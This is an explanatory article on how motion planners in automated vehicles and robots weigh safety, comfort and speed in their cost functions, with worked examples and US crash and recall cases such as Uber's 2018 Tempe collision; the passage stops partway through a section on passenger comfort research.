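# Specifying motion planner objectives to match human judgements of safe motion

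## What does a motion planner minimise?

A motion planner is the software in an automated car or robot that decides how the machine will move over the next few seconds. Most planners treat this as an optimisation problem. They compare possible motions by a numerical score, called the cost, and select the motion with the lowest score. Engineers try to define the cost so that motions people would call safe, comfortable and reasonably quick get low scores. How well these scores match people's judgements is a separate research problem that draws on control engineering, machine learning and studies of how people perceive risk.

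*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) describes the motion planner as one of four layers in a self-driving car's typical planning and control system. A route planner picks the roads, and a behavioural layer picks a manoeuvre, such as changing lane or stopping at a line. The motion planner turns that manoeuvre into an exact motion, and a feedback controller works the steering, throttle and brake to follow it. The motion must be physically possible for the vehicle, comfortable for the passenger and clear of the obstacles that the sensors have detected. Motion planning for mobile robots and robot arms is the same mathematical problem.

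### The objective and its parts

A *path* is a curve through space. A *trajectory* is a path that also specifies when the vehicle reaches each point. Two cars that follow the same path past a school gate, one at 20 km/h and the other at 50 km/h, have different trajectories. Timing also lets the planner account for moving objects, because it can compare the car's position at each moment with a pedestrian's expected position at that moment.

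The function that the planner minimises is its *objective*. For a trajectory $\tau$ lasting from time 0 to time $T$ (the planning horizon), a common form is

$$\min_{\tau}\; J(\tau) = w_1 c_1(\tau) + w_2 c_2(\tau) + \dots + w_n c_n(\tau)$$

subject to three conditions:

- $\tau$ starts at the vehicle's present state and ends in the goal region;
- at every moment $\tau$ stays clear of obstacles;
- $\tau$ respects the vehicle's physical limits, such as its tightest turn.

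Each $c_i$ is a *cost term*, which measures one thing about the trajectory, such as its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, felt as a jolt) or its closeness to people. Each $w_i$ is a *weight*, which sets how much that term counts relative to the others. The conditions are *hard constraints*, which every acceptable trajectory must meet whatever its cost. Some terms apply to the whole motion and others only to its ends, so *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) splits the cost into an integral over the trajectory and a terminal part that depends on the first and last states and times.

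The weights in an objective can determine which manoeuvre a planner chooses. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist, and its planner minimises the weighted sum of seconds lost (weight 1) and metres of clearance short of 1.5 (weight $w$). Staying behind loses 6 seconds and involves no shortfall, so its total is 6. Overtaking with 1 metre of clearance loses 1 second and falls 0.5 metres short, so its total is $1 + 0.5w$. The car therefore overtakes when $w$ is below 10 and stays behind when $w$ is above 10, although the physical danger of each manoeuvre is the same throughout. Only the ratio of the weights matters here, since doubling both doubles every total and leaves the order unchanged. A hard constraint of 1.5 metres would rule out this overtaking trajectory however much time it saved.

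*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a real objective has to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car. The designer must express each as a quantity and combine them into one real number per trajectory, so that the planner can rank the trajectories.

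### How planners search for a low cost

No planner solves the general problem exactly. Paden and colleagues explain that it is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast exact method for it. Planners approximate instead, and the car drives the motion that best meets the objective among those its search found. A bad motion can therefore come from the search as well as from the objective.

Graph search represents the vehicle's possible positions and headings as a finite set of points joined by short drivable segments. Each segment has a cost, and an algorithm such as Dijkstra's or A\* finds the chain of segments with the lowest total. A\* saves time by estimating the remaining cost, and it still finds the lowest-cost chain if the estimate never exceeds the true value. Graph search doesn't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best, but it can only return motions built from its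 segments. It suits terms that add up along the path, while a term such as the worst jolt on the trip is harder to handle because no single segment determines it.

A sampling-and-scoring planner generates a batch of complete candidate trajectories, scores each one and follows the best. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes one called DriveIRL, which drove a car on the Las Vegas Strip. In a typical scene it generates 50 to 150 candidates, with accelerations from −5 m/s² (hard braking) to a moderate 1.5 m/s². A safety filter serves as the hard constraint, discarding any candidate that fails its collision checks. A function learned from human driving then scores the rest as a weighted sum of features such as maximum jerk and time to collision (the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed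 and direction). Removing time to collision from the features raised the collision figure in simulation from 0.001 to 0.055. The planner can only choose from its batch, and all of DriveIRL's candidates return to the planned route, so no choice of weights could make the car pull over onto a verge.

Trajectory optimisation improves a single trajectory. The planner describes the motion by a finite list of numbers, such as the positions at successive instants, and a solver adjusts those numbers to lower the cost until no small change helps. This converges quickly, but a solver that starts with a plan to the left of an obstacle will usually finish on the left, even if passing on the right has a lower cost. Some planners therefore run a graph search first. *Graph-based Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Multi-model Branching and Admissible Heuristics* (Speidel, Ruof and Dietmayer, 2021)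 describes this combination as popular and argues that the graph search should already favour comfortable and safe behaviour, before the optimiser refines its rough result.

Optimisers can also treat constraints as terms in the objective. Paden and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. A penalty function adds a term that grows with the size of the violation. The solver can start from any trajectory, but its final trajectory may still violate the constraint. A barrier function adds a term that rises to infinity as the trajectory nears the limit. This keeps the result within the limit, but the starting trajectory must already satisfy the constraint. A limit that engineers describe as hard may therefore be implemented as a large penalty, so it is worth checking which a given planner uses.

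In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the vehicle to find the motion that minimises the objective over a short horizon. It carries out only the first fraction of a second of that motion, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again, several times a second. Each solution usually comes from trajectory optimisation, but sampling and scoring also works in this loop. In simulation, for example, DriveIRL followed each plan for one step of 0.2 seconds before replanning.

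Replanning has two consequences for the design of an objective. First, the objective leaves out costs beyond the planning horizon unless something else accounts for them. DriveIRL's filter handles this by checking whether a collision-free continuation still exists after the first part of a trajectory. Second, the passenger rides only the first step of each successive plan, so the ride can be rough if those plans are inconsistent, even when each one is smooth. DriveIRL's tests support this. Removing the feature that ties a new plan to the car's last second of motion cut the comfort score from 0.840 to 0.697, a bigger drop than removing any other feature caused, including maximum jerk.

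### Rewards, and neural models with no written cost

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions pay off, uses the same idea with the sign reversed. A *reward* is a negative cost. The program receives a reward $R$ at each step, as a function of the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the state that follows, and the rewards add up to the trajectory's return:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

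In Knox and colleagues' comparison of terms across several fields, a motion planner's cost is −1 times the return in reinforcement learning. Unlike motion planning, reinforcement learning looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and it maximises the return averaged over the situations the policy encounters. Knox and colleagues warn that even a perfect optimiser can do no better than the metric it optimises, which applies to both methods.

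Many recent driving models turn camera images into a trajectory without a written planning cost. An objective still shapes them, most often through the loss minimised in training. Imitation of recorded human driving remains the dominant kind of training, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of such models by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026). In its simplest form, the loss is the distance between the model's trajectory and the one the human drove, so the model learns to stay close to the recording. Guan and colleagues object that a recorded trajectory is one driver's response on one occasion, and that other responses may have been just as good. This loss can also score a safe plan and a collision equally. If the recorded driver passed a parked van with 30 centimetres to spare, a plan half a metre further from the van and a plan half a metre closer to it are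 equally far from the recording, but the closer one hits the van.

Some models are trained with a reward instead of, or on top of, the imitation loss. Guan and colleagues describe one, WAM-Flow, that is trained further with rewards for safety, progress and comfort. Other models reintroduce an explicit cost when selecting their output. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a cost for each of many trajectories the car could physically follow. The system blends the low-cost trajectories within each type of manoeuvre, then selects the blend with the lowest cost. The planning part of the network's training loss is a weighted sum of three terms.

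Two of the three terms reward selecting the blend nearest the human's trajectory and pulling it closer. The third, a ranking term, deals with the parked van. It requires every sampled trajectory to cost more than the human's by a margin, which rises sharply if the trajectory collides or leaves the road, however close it is to the human's. The terms' weights are like any others, except that they act during training, so changing one means retraining. The predicted costs are easier to adjust, because an outside signal, such as data from a traffic light, can raise a trajectory's cost to the maximum during driving without retraining.

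### Open-loop scoring and closed-loop testing

*Open-loop scoring* grades a planned trajectory against recorded traffic, so the car never drives the plan and the traffic does not react to it. The simplest measure is the average distance between the planned positions and those of the recorded human driver. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) computes this distance over horizons of 2.5 to 6.4 seconds. It also computes the share of plans that would overlap another road user's recorded position.

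In *closed-loop testing*, the planner drives a simulated car. Each new plan starts from where the last one took the car, and the surrounding traffic responds. Some tests described as closed-loop leave out the traffic's response. The DriveIRL simulations moved the car along its own plans but replayed all other traffic from the recording, so a car that drove more slowly than the original human could be hit from behind by a vehicle that would have braked in reality. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore treat their safety score as a lower bound.

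Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. On nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that learned planners were good at forecasting what the human would do but poor at driving safely in closed loop, while planners with hand-written rules showed the reverse. The problem persists in more recent planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between distance from the human's trajectory and closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score, 37.72 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had the best score, 65.89, despite a larger distance.

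Guan and colleagues explain why. Open-loop scoring tests plans only from positions that a competent human reached. In closed loop, a small error puts the car somewhere slightly unusual, the next plan starts from there, and errors can compound. Open-loop distance also penalises a good manoeuvre that differs from the human's.

A better open-loop score narrows the gap. The NAVSIM benchmark replaces distance with a rule-based score, a number computed from fixed driving rules and thresholds:

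$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for causing no collision and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, and a zero on either makes the whole score zero. The rest is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. Eight planners is a small sample, and some ranked differently on the two benchmarks. SafeDrive had the best collision and time-to-collision figures of the eight but came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. However, they also say that the test protocol behind these figures reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so the cause is less certain than they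 suggest.

Open-loop replay is a poor way to assess progress. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, tested two planners in closed loop and found overall scores only 0.02 apart, although one drove more aggressively and the other committed proportionally fewer infractions. Open-loop replay could not have shown this difference, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

### Cost, measured risk and human judgement

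Even a closed-loop score reflects its designers' choices. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, and the factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.50. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian therefore gets the same score as a car that covers half the route and commits no infractions, though few people would call those drives equally good.

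Three quantities are easy to confuse. The *cost* is the number the planner computes for a motion before it is carried out, using sensor data and the output of a prediction model. *Measured risk* is an estimate of physical danger made outside the planner, such as how often the motion leads to a collision in testing or the shortest time to collision. A *judgement* is what a person reports, as a rating, a choice between two motions or a complaint. When the judgement concerns safety, researchers call it perceived safety.

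The cost, the risk and people's judgements of safety can each change without the others. In the cyclist example, raising the weight from 4 to 20 increased the cost of overtaking from 3 to 11 but did not change how dangerous the manoeuvre was. Risk can also change without affecting the cost. DriveIRL predicts that pedestrians will keep their present speed and direction, so someone standing at the kerb and about to step out adds nothing to the cost until they move. Judgements vary from person to person. Knox and colleagues think a driving objective should reflect the interests of people including the passenger, the cyclist and the driver waiting behind, who may disagree about whether one metre was enough.

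## Why can the cheapest motion be uncomfortable or unsafe?

An optimiser can choose any motion that its objective allows, including motions the engineers never considered. If a bad motion scores even slightly better than a good one, for example because its path is a few centimetres shorter, the planner selects the bad one every time.

### A robot passing a person

A delivery robot has to travel 10 m along a corridor, and a person stands beside the midpoint of its straight route. The robot drives in a straight line to a point at distance $d$ from the person, then in a straight line to its goal. Each half of the trip is the long side of a right-angled triangle, so the whole path has length

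$$L(d) = 2\sqrt{25 + d^2}$$

Suppose the planner minimizes path length alone, with a hard constraint that the clearance $d$ must be at least 0.3 m. The path gets longer as $d$ grows, so the robot passes at exactly 0.3 m. Passing at 1.2 m would give 0.9 m more clearance and add 0.27 m to the path, which takes roughly a quarter of a second at walking pace.

The usual repair is a cost term for closeness. One simple choice shrinks exponentially with distance:

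$$J(d) = 2\sqrt{25 + d^2} + w\,e^{-2d}$$

The weight $w$ is in metres of path. The lowest cost lies where one more centimetre of clearance adds as much path as it removes in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that produces any chosen clearance:

$$w = \frac{d\,e^{2d}}{\sqrt{25 + d^2}}$$

| Weight $w$ | Clearance the robot keeps | Path beyond 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.11 | 0.30 m | 0.02 m |
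| 0.5 | 0.67 m | 0.09 m |
| 1 | 0.88 m | 0.15 m |
| 2.57 | 1.20 m | 0.28 m |
| 5.14 | 1.46 m | 0.42 m |
| 10.28 | 1.73 m | 0.58 m |

With a weight below about 0.11, the robot still drives along the 0.3 m limit, exactly as it would without the term. A weight of about 2.6 moves the robot out to 1.2 m, and doubling that weight adds only about 0.26 m. If an engineer hears that the robot passes too close and raises the weight by a fifth, the robot would move less than 7 cm farther away, which the person in the corridor might not notice.

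### Shortest and fastest motions run along the limits

The robot leaves only 0.3 m of clearance because a shortest path can bend only where it touches the edge of the permitted space. If the path bent in open space, the robot could shorten it by cutting the corner. Engineers may have meant 0.3 m as the least clearance they would tolerate in a tight spot, but minimising length makes it the normal clearance, even in a wide, empty corridor.

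Minimising time also pushes acceleration to its limits. If a car must travel 48 m from standstill to standstill as fast as possible, with acceleration and braking both capped at 3 m/s², it accelerates at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s² for another 4. Halfway through, the acceleration switches instantly from one limit to the other, which throws the passenger forward against the belt. Taking 3.3 seconds longer would halve both the acceleration and the braking, but the slower motion scores worse under an objective that counts only time.

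If the limits were tighter, the robot would still move right up to them. With a minimum distance of 1.2 m, it would pass everyone at 1.2 m where there was room, and would have no permitted path in a corridor too narrow to allow that distance.

### What the objective leaves out has no value

The robot's objective so far doesn't include speed. Passing the person slowly and passing quickly have the same path length, so the planner scores them equally. Adding only a term for travel time makes the planner choose the faster pass. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s over the 2 m nearest the person would add 1.3 seconds to the trip, and no term in the objective rewards the lower speed.

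If the objective has no term for a quantity, the planner will therefore give up any amount of it for any gain in something the objective does count, even a millisecond saved. Here the objective has no term for the person's surprise at a machine coming from behind, or for the trouble caused to someone walking behind the robot. On a road, a planner that counts the cyclist ahead but ignores the motorcyclist behind would penalize a sudden stop only for the jolt to its own passenger.

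Designers may leave a quantity out of the objective because it is hard to measure, because nobody complained about it during testing, or because they assumed another term covered it. For instance, they often use clearance as a proxy for perceived safety, though studies of passengers and pedestrians find that people respond to more than distance.

### A weight fits the situation in which someone tuned it

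Even when the objective has a term for everything that matters, its designer must still choose the weights. If the weight on a safety term is too low, the planner will reduce safety for small gains elsewhere, as in the example of overtaking the cyclist. In the corridor, a weight of 0.5 would restore only 0.37 m of the 0.9 m of clearance lost on the shortest path.

The right weight also depends on the situation. With $w$ at 2.6, the robot keeps 1.2 m from the person on its 10 m trip. On a 4 m trip past the same person, the clearance falls to 0.92 m, because a swerve lengthens a short path more. On a 40 m trip, it rises to 1.71 m. The person's feelings about robots presumably don't change with the length of the trip. An engineer who tuned the weight in a long hallway until colleagues were satisfied would find that the robot passes closer to people in a small room.

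Weights are hard to check by looking at them because the clearance produced by a weight of, say, 2.6 depends on the geometry of the surroundings.

### A single predicted future hides the risk

The person in the corridor has stood still so far. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they stay put and a 10% chance that they step half a metre towards the robot's route as it passes. A planner that uses only the most likely future leaves 0.3 m between the robot and the place where the person is standing now, so there is a 10% chance that the person steps into the robot.

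Meeting the 0.3 m limit in both futures requires a clearance of 0.8 m, which lengthens the path by 11 cm. The planner that skipped this detour could not account for its benefit, because the prediction left out the future with a 10% probability. DriveIRL makes the same kind of prediction by assuming that pedestrians keep their present speed and direction.

A planner can also go wrong by averaging the possible futures into one. If a pedestrian at the kerb is equally likely to wait or to cross, the average prediction puts them partway into the road, where they won't be in either case. The planner might then steer around that empty spot and into one of the two places where the pedestrian could be.

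Averaging the *costs* over the futures is sounder, but it may not change the motion much. With the exponential penalty and a weight of 2.6, including the 10% chance of a step moves the robot out by only about 6 cm, because the penalty rises too gently for a rare close approach to add much to the average. For unlikely contact to affect the plan more, either the cost must rise steeply near contact or the planner must apply its hard limit to the unlikely futures as well.

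### Replanning can make the robot waver

If the person instead stands directly on the robot's line, the planner scores passing on the left and passing on the right equally. The robot measures the person's position many times a second, with errors of a few centimetres. If one measurement places the person 5 cm left of the line, passing on the right at 1.2 m is shorter by less than 5 cm in a trip of more than 10 m, but that is enough for the planner to choose the right. If the next measurement places the person 5 cm right of the line, the planner switches to the left.

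A robot that keeps replanning can veer one way and then the other as it gets steadily closer to a person, even if each plan keeps a generous distance. The person can't tell which way it will go. An objective that scores one plan at a time does not measure this wavering.

A penalty for changing sides prevents this. If the penalty equalled 0.2 m of extra path, the robot at the start of its trip would keep to its first choice until the person's measured position moved about 21 cm off the line. DriveIRL's feature linking each new plan to the car's last second of motion serves a similar purpose. But if the penalty is too large, a robot that first chose the left will stay left even after the person has stepped that way.

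### Too much caution and the robot stops

Most of the remedies above require more room, and together they can leave the robot with no permitted path in a crowded place. Suppose it must pass between two people and the gap is 1.4 m wider than the robot. Keeping 0.3 m on each side takes 0.6 m, so it fits. If the planner also allows for either person stepping half a metre inwards, it needs 0.8 m on each side, or 1.6 m in all, and the gap is too narrow. The robot then stops, even though the people may well be standing still and waiting for it to come through.

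Once a crowd becomes dense enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres even though a workable path usually exists. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). The problem gets worse the further ahead the planner predicts. A walker who might drift half a metre per second to either side could be anywhere in a strip 4 m wide after 4 seconds, and a few such strips cover a hallway.

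Trautman and Krause argued that predicting people more precisely, or capping the uncertainty, does not address the cause. If a row of people walks towards the robot with gaps too narrow for it, even a perfect forecast of where each would walk if the robot were absent contains no opening. Pedestrians get through such rows because the people coming the other way turn a shoulder or shift half a step. Trautman and Krause therefore modelled the robot and the crowd together, so that the plan could include people making room, and tested the model on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building.

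Their remedy makes pedestrians partly responsible for safety. A robot whose planner assumes people will give way will press forward, but someone looking at a phone may not move aside. The engineer still has to decide how much cooperation to count on, and that decision affects how cautious the robot is as much as the weight on clearance does.

A stationary robot isn't always safe. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed crashes involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and found that when the vehicles made mistakes, they were almost always being too cautious. In one case, a Waymo stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. The review also cites Waymo's own estimate that its vehicles have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities, so a cautious planner can have a good overall record and still make mistakes like this.

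### Reading the road record

Companies rarely publish their planners' objectives, so outsiders have to infer why a car moved as it did from the event itself and from what the company told investigators. Several parts of the system can produce the same motion. If a car brakes hard for a plastic bag, *perception*, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a list of objects, may have classified the bag as something solid. The system may have predicted that the bag would move into the car's lane. It may have had the right information but an objective that penalized hard braking too little. Or a computer may have failed and triggered an emergency stop.

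The cases below come from the United States, where crash investigations and recall filings are public. None of these records lists the planner's cost weights, so they can suggest a problem with the objective but cannot prove that a cost term was at fault.

### Uber's crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

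The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 71 km/h. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It changed her label several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each change erased her recorded movement, so the system treated her as a new object. It predicted that "other" objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, it predicted for more than four seconds that she would stay out of the car's path.

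At 1.5 seconds before impact she was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds she was fully in its path and the steering plan no longer worked. The system then followed rules that Uber had written for emergencies.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. On detecting one, the system held back from braking for a full second, a step that Uber called action suppression. The pause gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real, and gave the human operator time to take over, though no alert told her to. If the danger remained when the second was up, the software had two options:

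- if braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, it braked as hard as they allowed;
- if it could not, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

In Tempe the pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the woman, so the system chose the gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 63 km/h. The car could physically have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road.

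Streetsblog USA (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary finding that, according to Uber, emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to the more exact final report, the system could brake hard, but only after a delay, within limits, and if doing so would prevent the crash altogether.

Perception and prediction failed first, and those failures used up most of the available time. The emergency rules were separate design choices that resemble several of the mechanisms above. Braking only when it would prevent a collision leaves out the benefit of a slower collision, although impact speed greatly affects the harm to the person being hit. The jerk limit also reduced how much the car could slow before impact. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². Only 1.2 seconds remained,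 so the car could not have reached that maximum even without the pause.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable, but concluded that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, let the car brake to soften an impact and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which allowed the car to reach its maximum permitted braking in 0.35 seconds. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

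It is harder to say how much the braking rules affected the outcome. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. But by then Uber had improved classification and prediction as well as the braking rules, so the simulation can't isolate the effect of the braking rules.

A simulation by Volvo gives more direct evidence on late braking. It tested the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off. Volvo estimated that this braking would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, because a slower car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was assessing its own product. But 1.4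 seconds is close to the 1.2 seconds that remained when Uber's system recognised the emergency, which suggests that hard braking at that point could have helped a great deal.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the failure of the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. It described the planner in terms of rules and thresholds, so we cannot tell from its account whether the weights in Uber's ordinary driving objective contributed.

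### Tesla's rolling stops, 2022

The Tempe car failed to recognise what was in front of it, but the software in Tesla's rolling-stop recall did what its designers intended. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing US law requires for vehicle recalls, covers 53,822 cars with the test version of its Full Self-Driving software. A feature called "rolling stop" let these cars pass through junctions with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping.

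Tesla set seven conditions for the car to go through a stop sign without stopping completely. The driver had to have enabled the feature in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at below 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

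This evidence suggests that the problem lay in the specification of what the car should do, rather than in perception or a system fault. Somebody decided that, when the junction appeared clear, saving time and keeping the ride smooth mattered more than making a full stop. Many human drivers make the same choice, and a passenger might have preferred the smoother ride. But the stop sign also protects cyclists whom neither a driver nor a camera has noticed. A rule that drops the stop whenever the car detects nobody removes that protection when the car has failed to detect someone.

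Tesla introduced the feature in October 2020 and agreed to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths related to it. The filing describes the danger only as a possibility and does not establish whether rolling stops raised the collision rate. It also does not explain how the software produced the behaviour. The list of conditions looks like a rule for switching off a hard constraint, but the software could also have used a cost term for stopping.

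A year later, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 vehicles with the same software (Fortune, 2023). The regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included failing to stop completely. Since the rolling-stop feature had supposedly been disabled, the cause might have been different this time, such as late detection or behaviour learned from human driving.

### Zoox's hard braking, 2025

Too much caution can also hurt people. Zoox, a robotaxi company in California, recalled the software of 258 vehicles in March 2025 after sudden braking led to rear-end collisions. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the regulator's summary closing its investigation, concludes that the vehicles contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries.

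Zoox's chronology describes the two crashes that prompted the investigation. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was speeding up behind a Zoox test vehicle, apparently to overtake, when the vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. The motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up quickly behind another test vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the back of the vehicle.

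The two faults seem to come from different parts of the software. In the cyclist case, Zoox told the regulator that the software may have reacted "over-cautiously". Claims Journal (2025) adds that this could happen when the vehicle's traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The software apparently detected the cyclist and responded too strongly, which suggests a fault in the decision, and so in the objective or a braking rule. In the motorcycle case, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision", which suggests a fault in prediction.

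An objective that ignored traffic behind the car could explain the first crash, but there are other possible explanations. The software may have accounted for the motorcyclist but given the cyclist more weight, or a separate safety system may have applied the brakes without input from the planner. Ignoring traffic behind the car explains the second crash poorly, because the software was predicting the movement of the motorcyclist coming from behind. Its mistake was to brake in response, which could only bring the motorcycle closer.

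Zoox said that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024 and that neither had occurred on its driverless vehicles. It told NHTSA that it did not consider either one a defect, because the situations were rare and the consequences mild, but it filed the recall in light of NHTSA's position. The disagreement was partly about how much a rare jolt should count against the caution that produces it, and a weight in the planner sets the same trade-off.

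Zoox's later recalls involved other faults. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers software on 270 vehicles. According to a summary of that recall, *Ads software error may cause crash* (2025), a Zoox vehicle could mispredict the movement of another vehicle that approached slowly from the side and stopped, and might then be unable to avoid a crash. In that case, the plan would rest on a wrong prediction. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), filed that December, Zoox reported that its vehicles had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. Either a low weight on lane-keeping or an error in locating the lines could cause this.

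### Injuries to test drivers

Recalls are more likely to record danger to other road users than harm to the people on board. In 2026 TechCrunch reported on injuries to test drivers in Waymo and Zoox vehicles, using data that employers submitted to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* gives TechCrunch's count as at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains.

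Eleven of them, all from 2025, came from Transdev, a contractor that employs Waymo's testers. Aggressive braking caused most of these, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

The incidents have different causes. Some Zoox drivers described abrupt braking for road debris that did not exist. This is a perception failure, because the planner responded reasonably to a false detection. Others described what they called a "nogo" event, in which an internal problem shuts down the whole driving system and the vehicle stops abruptly. Changing the planner's weights would not prevent this system fault, although engineers choose how hard the vehicle brakes when it shuts down.

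SlashGear reports the case that comes closest to raising a question about the planner's objective. A Waymo braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. The children were real, and most people would want the car to stop for them even if that injured the driver. But we can't tell whether it had to brake that hard, because the published accounts don't give its speed, how far away the children were when it detected them, or whether it could have slowed earlier and more gently. At least two other Waymo incidents had no clear reason. BGR raises the possibility of a misperceived obstacle, but that is conjecture.

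The figures also don't give a rate. Waymo pointed to tens of millions of miles its vehicles had driven with human operators, and Zoox said that the injuries were minimal against millions of test miles and that hard braking is sometimes necessary. Neither company's reply included how often its cars brake hard without hurting anyone, which would be a better measure of the planner. Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, after the recalled software had been replaced. It is unknown whether paying passengers have had the same experience, because Zoox's injury reports to the workplace regulator cover only its employees.

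## What makes people judge a motion safe or comfortable?

Violent braking caused the test drivers' injuries, but most discomfort in an ordinary ride comes from much smaller forces. Researchers can study these by moving people on a platform and asking them how it felt.

### Acceleration and jerk

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) provides one set of comfort limits. In the study, 23 university staff and students each sat in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, they felt 136 brief pushes forwards, backwards, left or right, with peak accelerations between 0.4 and 2 m/s². They rated each push for discomfort, with 100 for an average push, and afterwards matched their numbers to labels running from "excellent" to "terrible".

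Stronger acceleration meant more discomfort for 22 of the 23. For a forward push, the typical limits were:

| Label | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.28 m/s² |
| Very good | up to 0.56 m/s² |
| Good | up to 0.89 m/s² |
| So-so | up to 1.23 m/s² |
| Bad | up to 1.89 m/s² |
| Very bad | up to 2.12 m/s² |
| Terrible | above 2.12 m/s² |

Every limit is 0.10 m/s² lower for a backward push, which is what braking feels like, and 0.25 m/s² lower for a sideways one. The 2.12 figure is an extrapolation, because it lies slightly beyond the strongest push in the experiment.

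These limits are strict compared with real traffic. When de Winkel and colleagues recorded city driving in The Hague, the 99th percentile of acceleration was 2.2 m/s², which falls in the table's "terrible" range. The limits may be strict partly because the participants had their eyes closed. Participants said that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable in itself, and a passenger who can see the bend ahead would probably tolerate stronger acceleration.

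The result for jerk was a surprise. De Winkel and colleagues had expected higher jerk to feel worse, but it made the push more comfortable for 12 people and less comfortable for only 6. The likely reason is duration. For a smooth push with peak acceleration $A$ and peak jerk $J$, the whole push lasts

$$T = \frac{2\pi A}{J}$$

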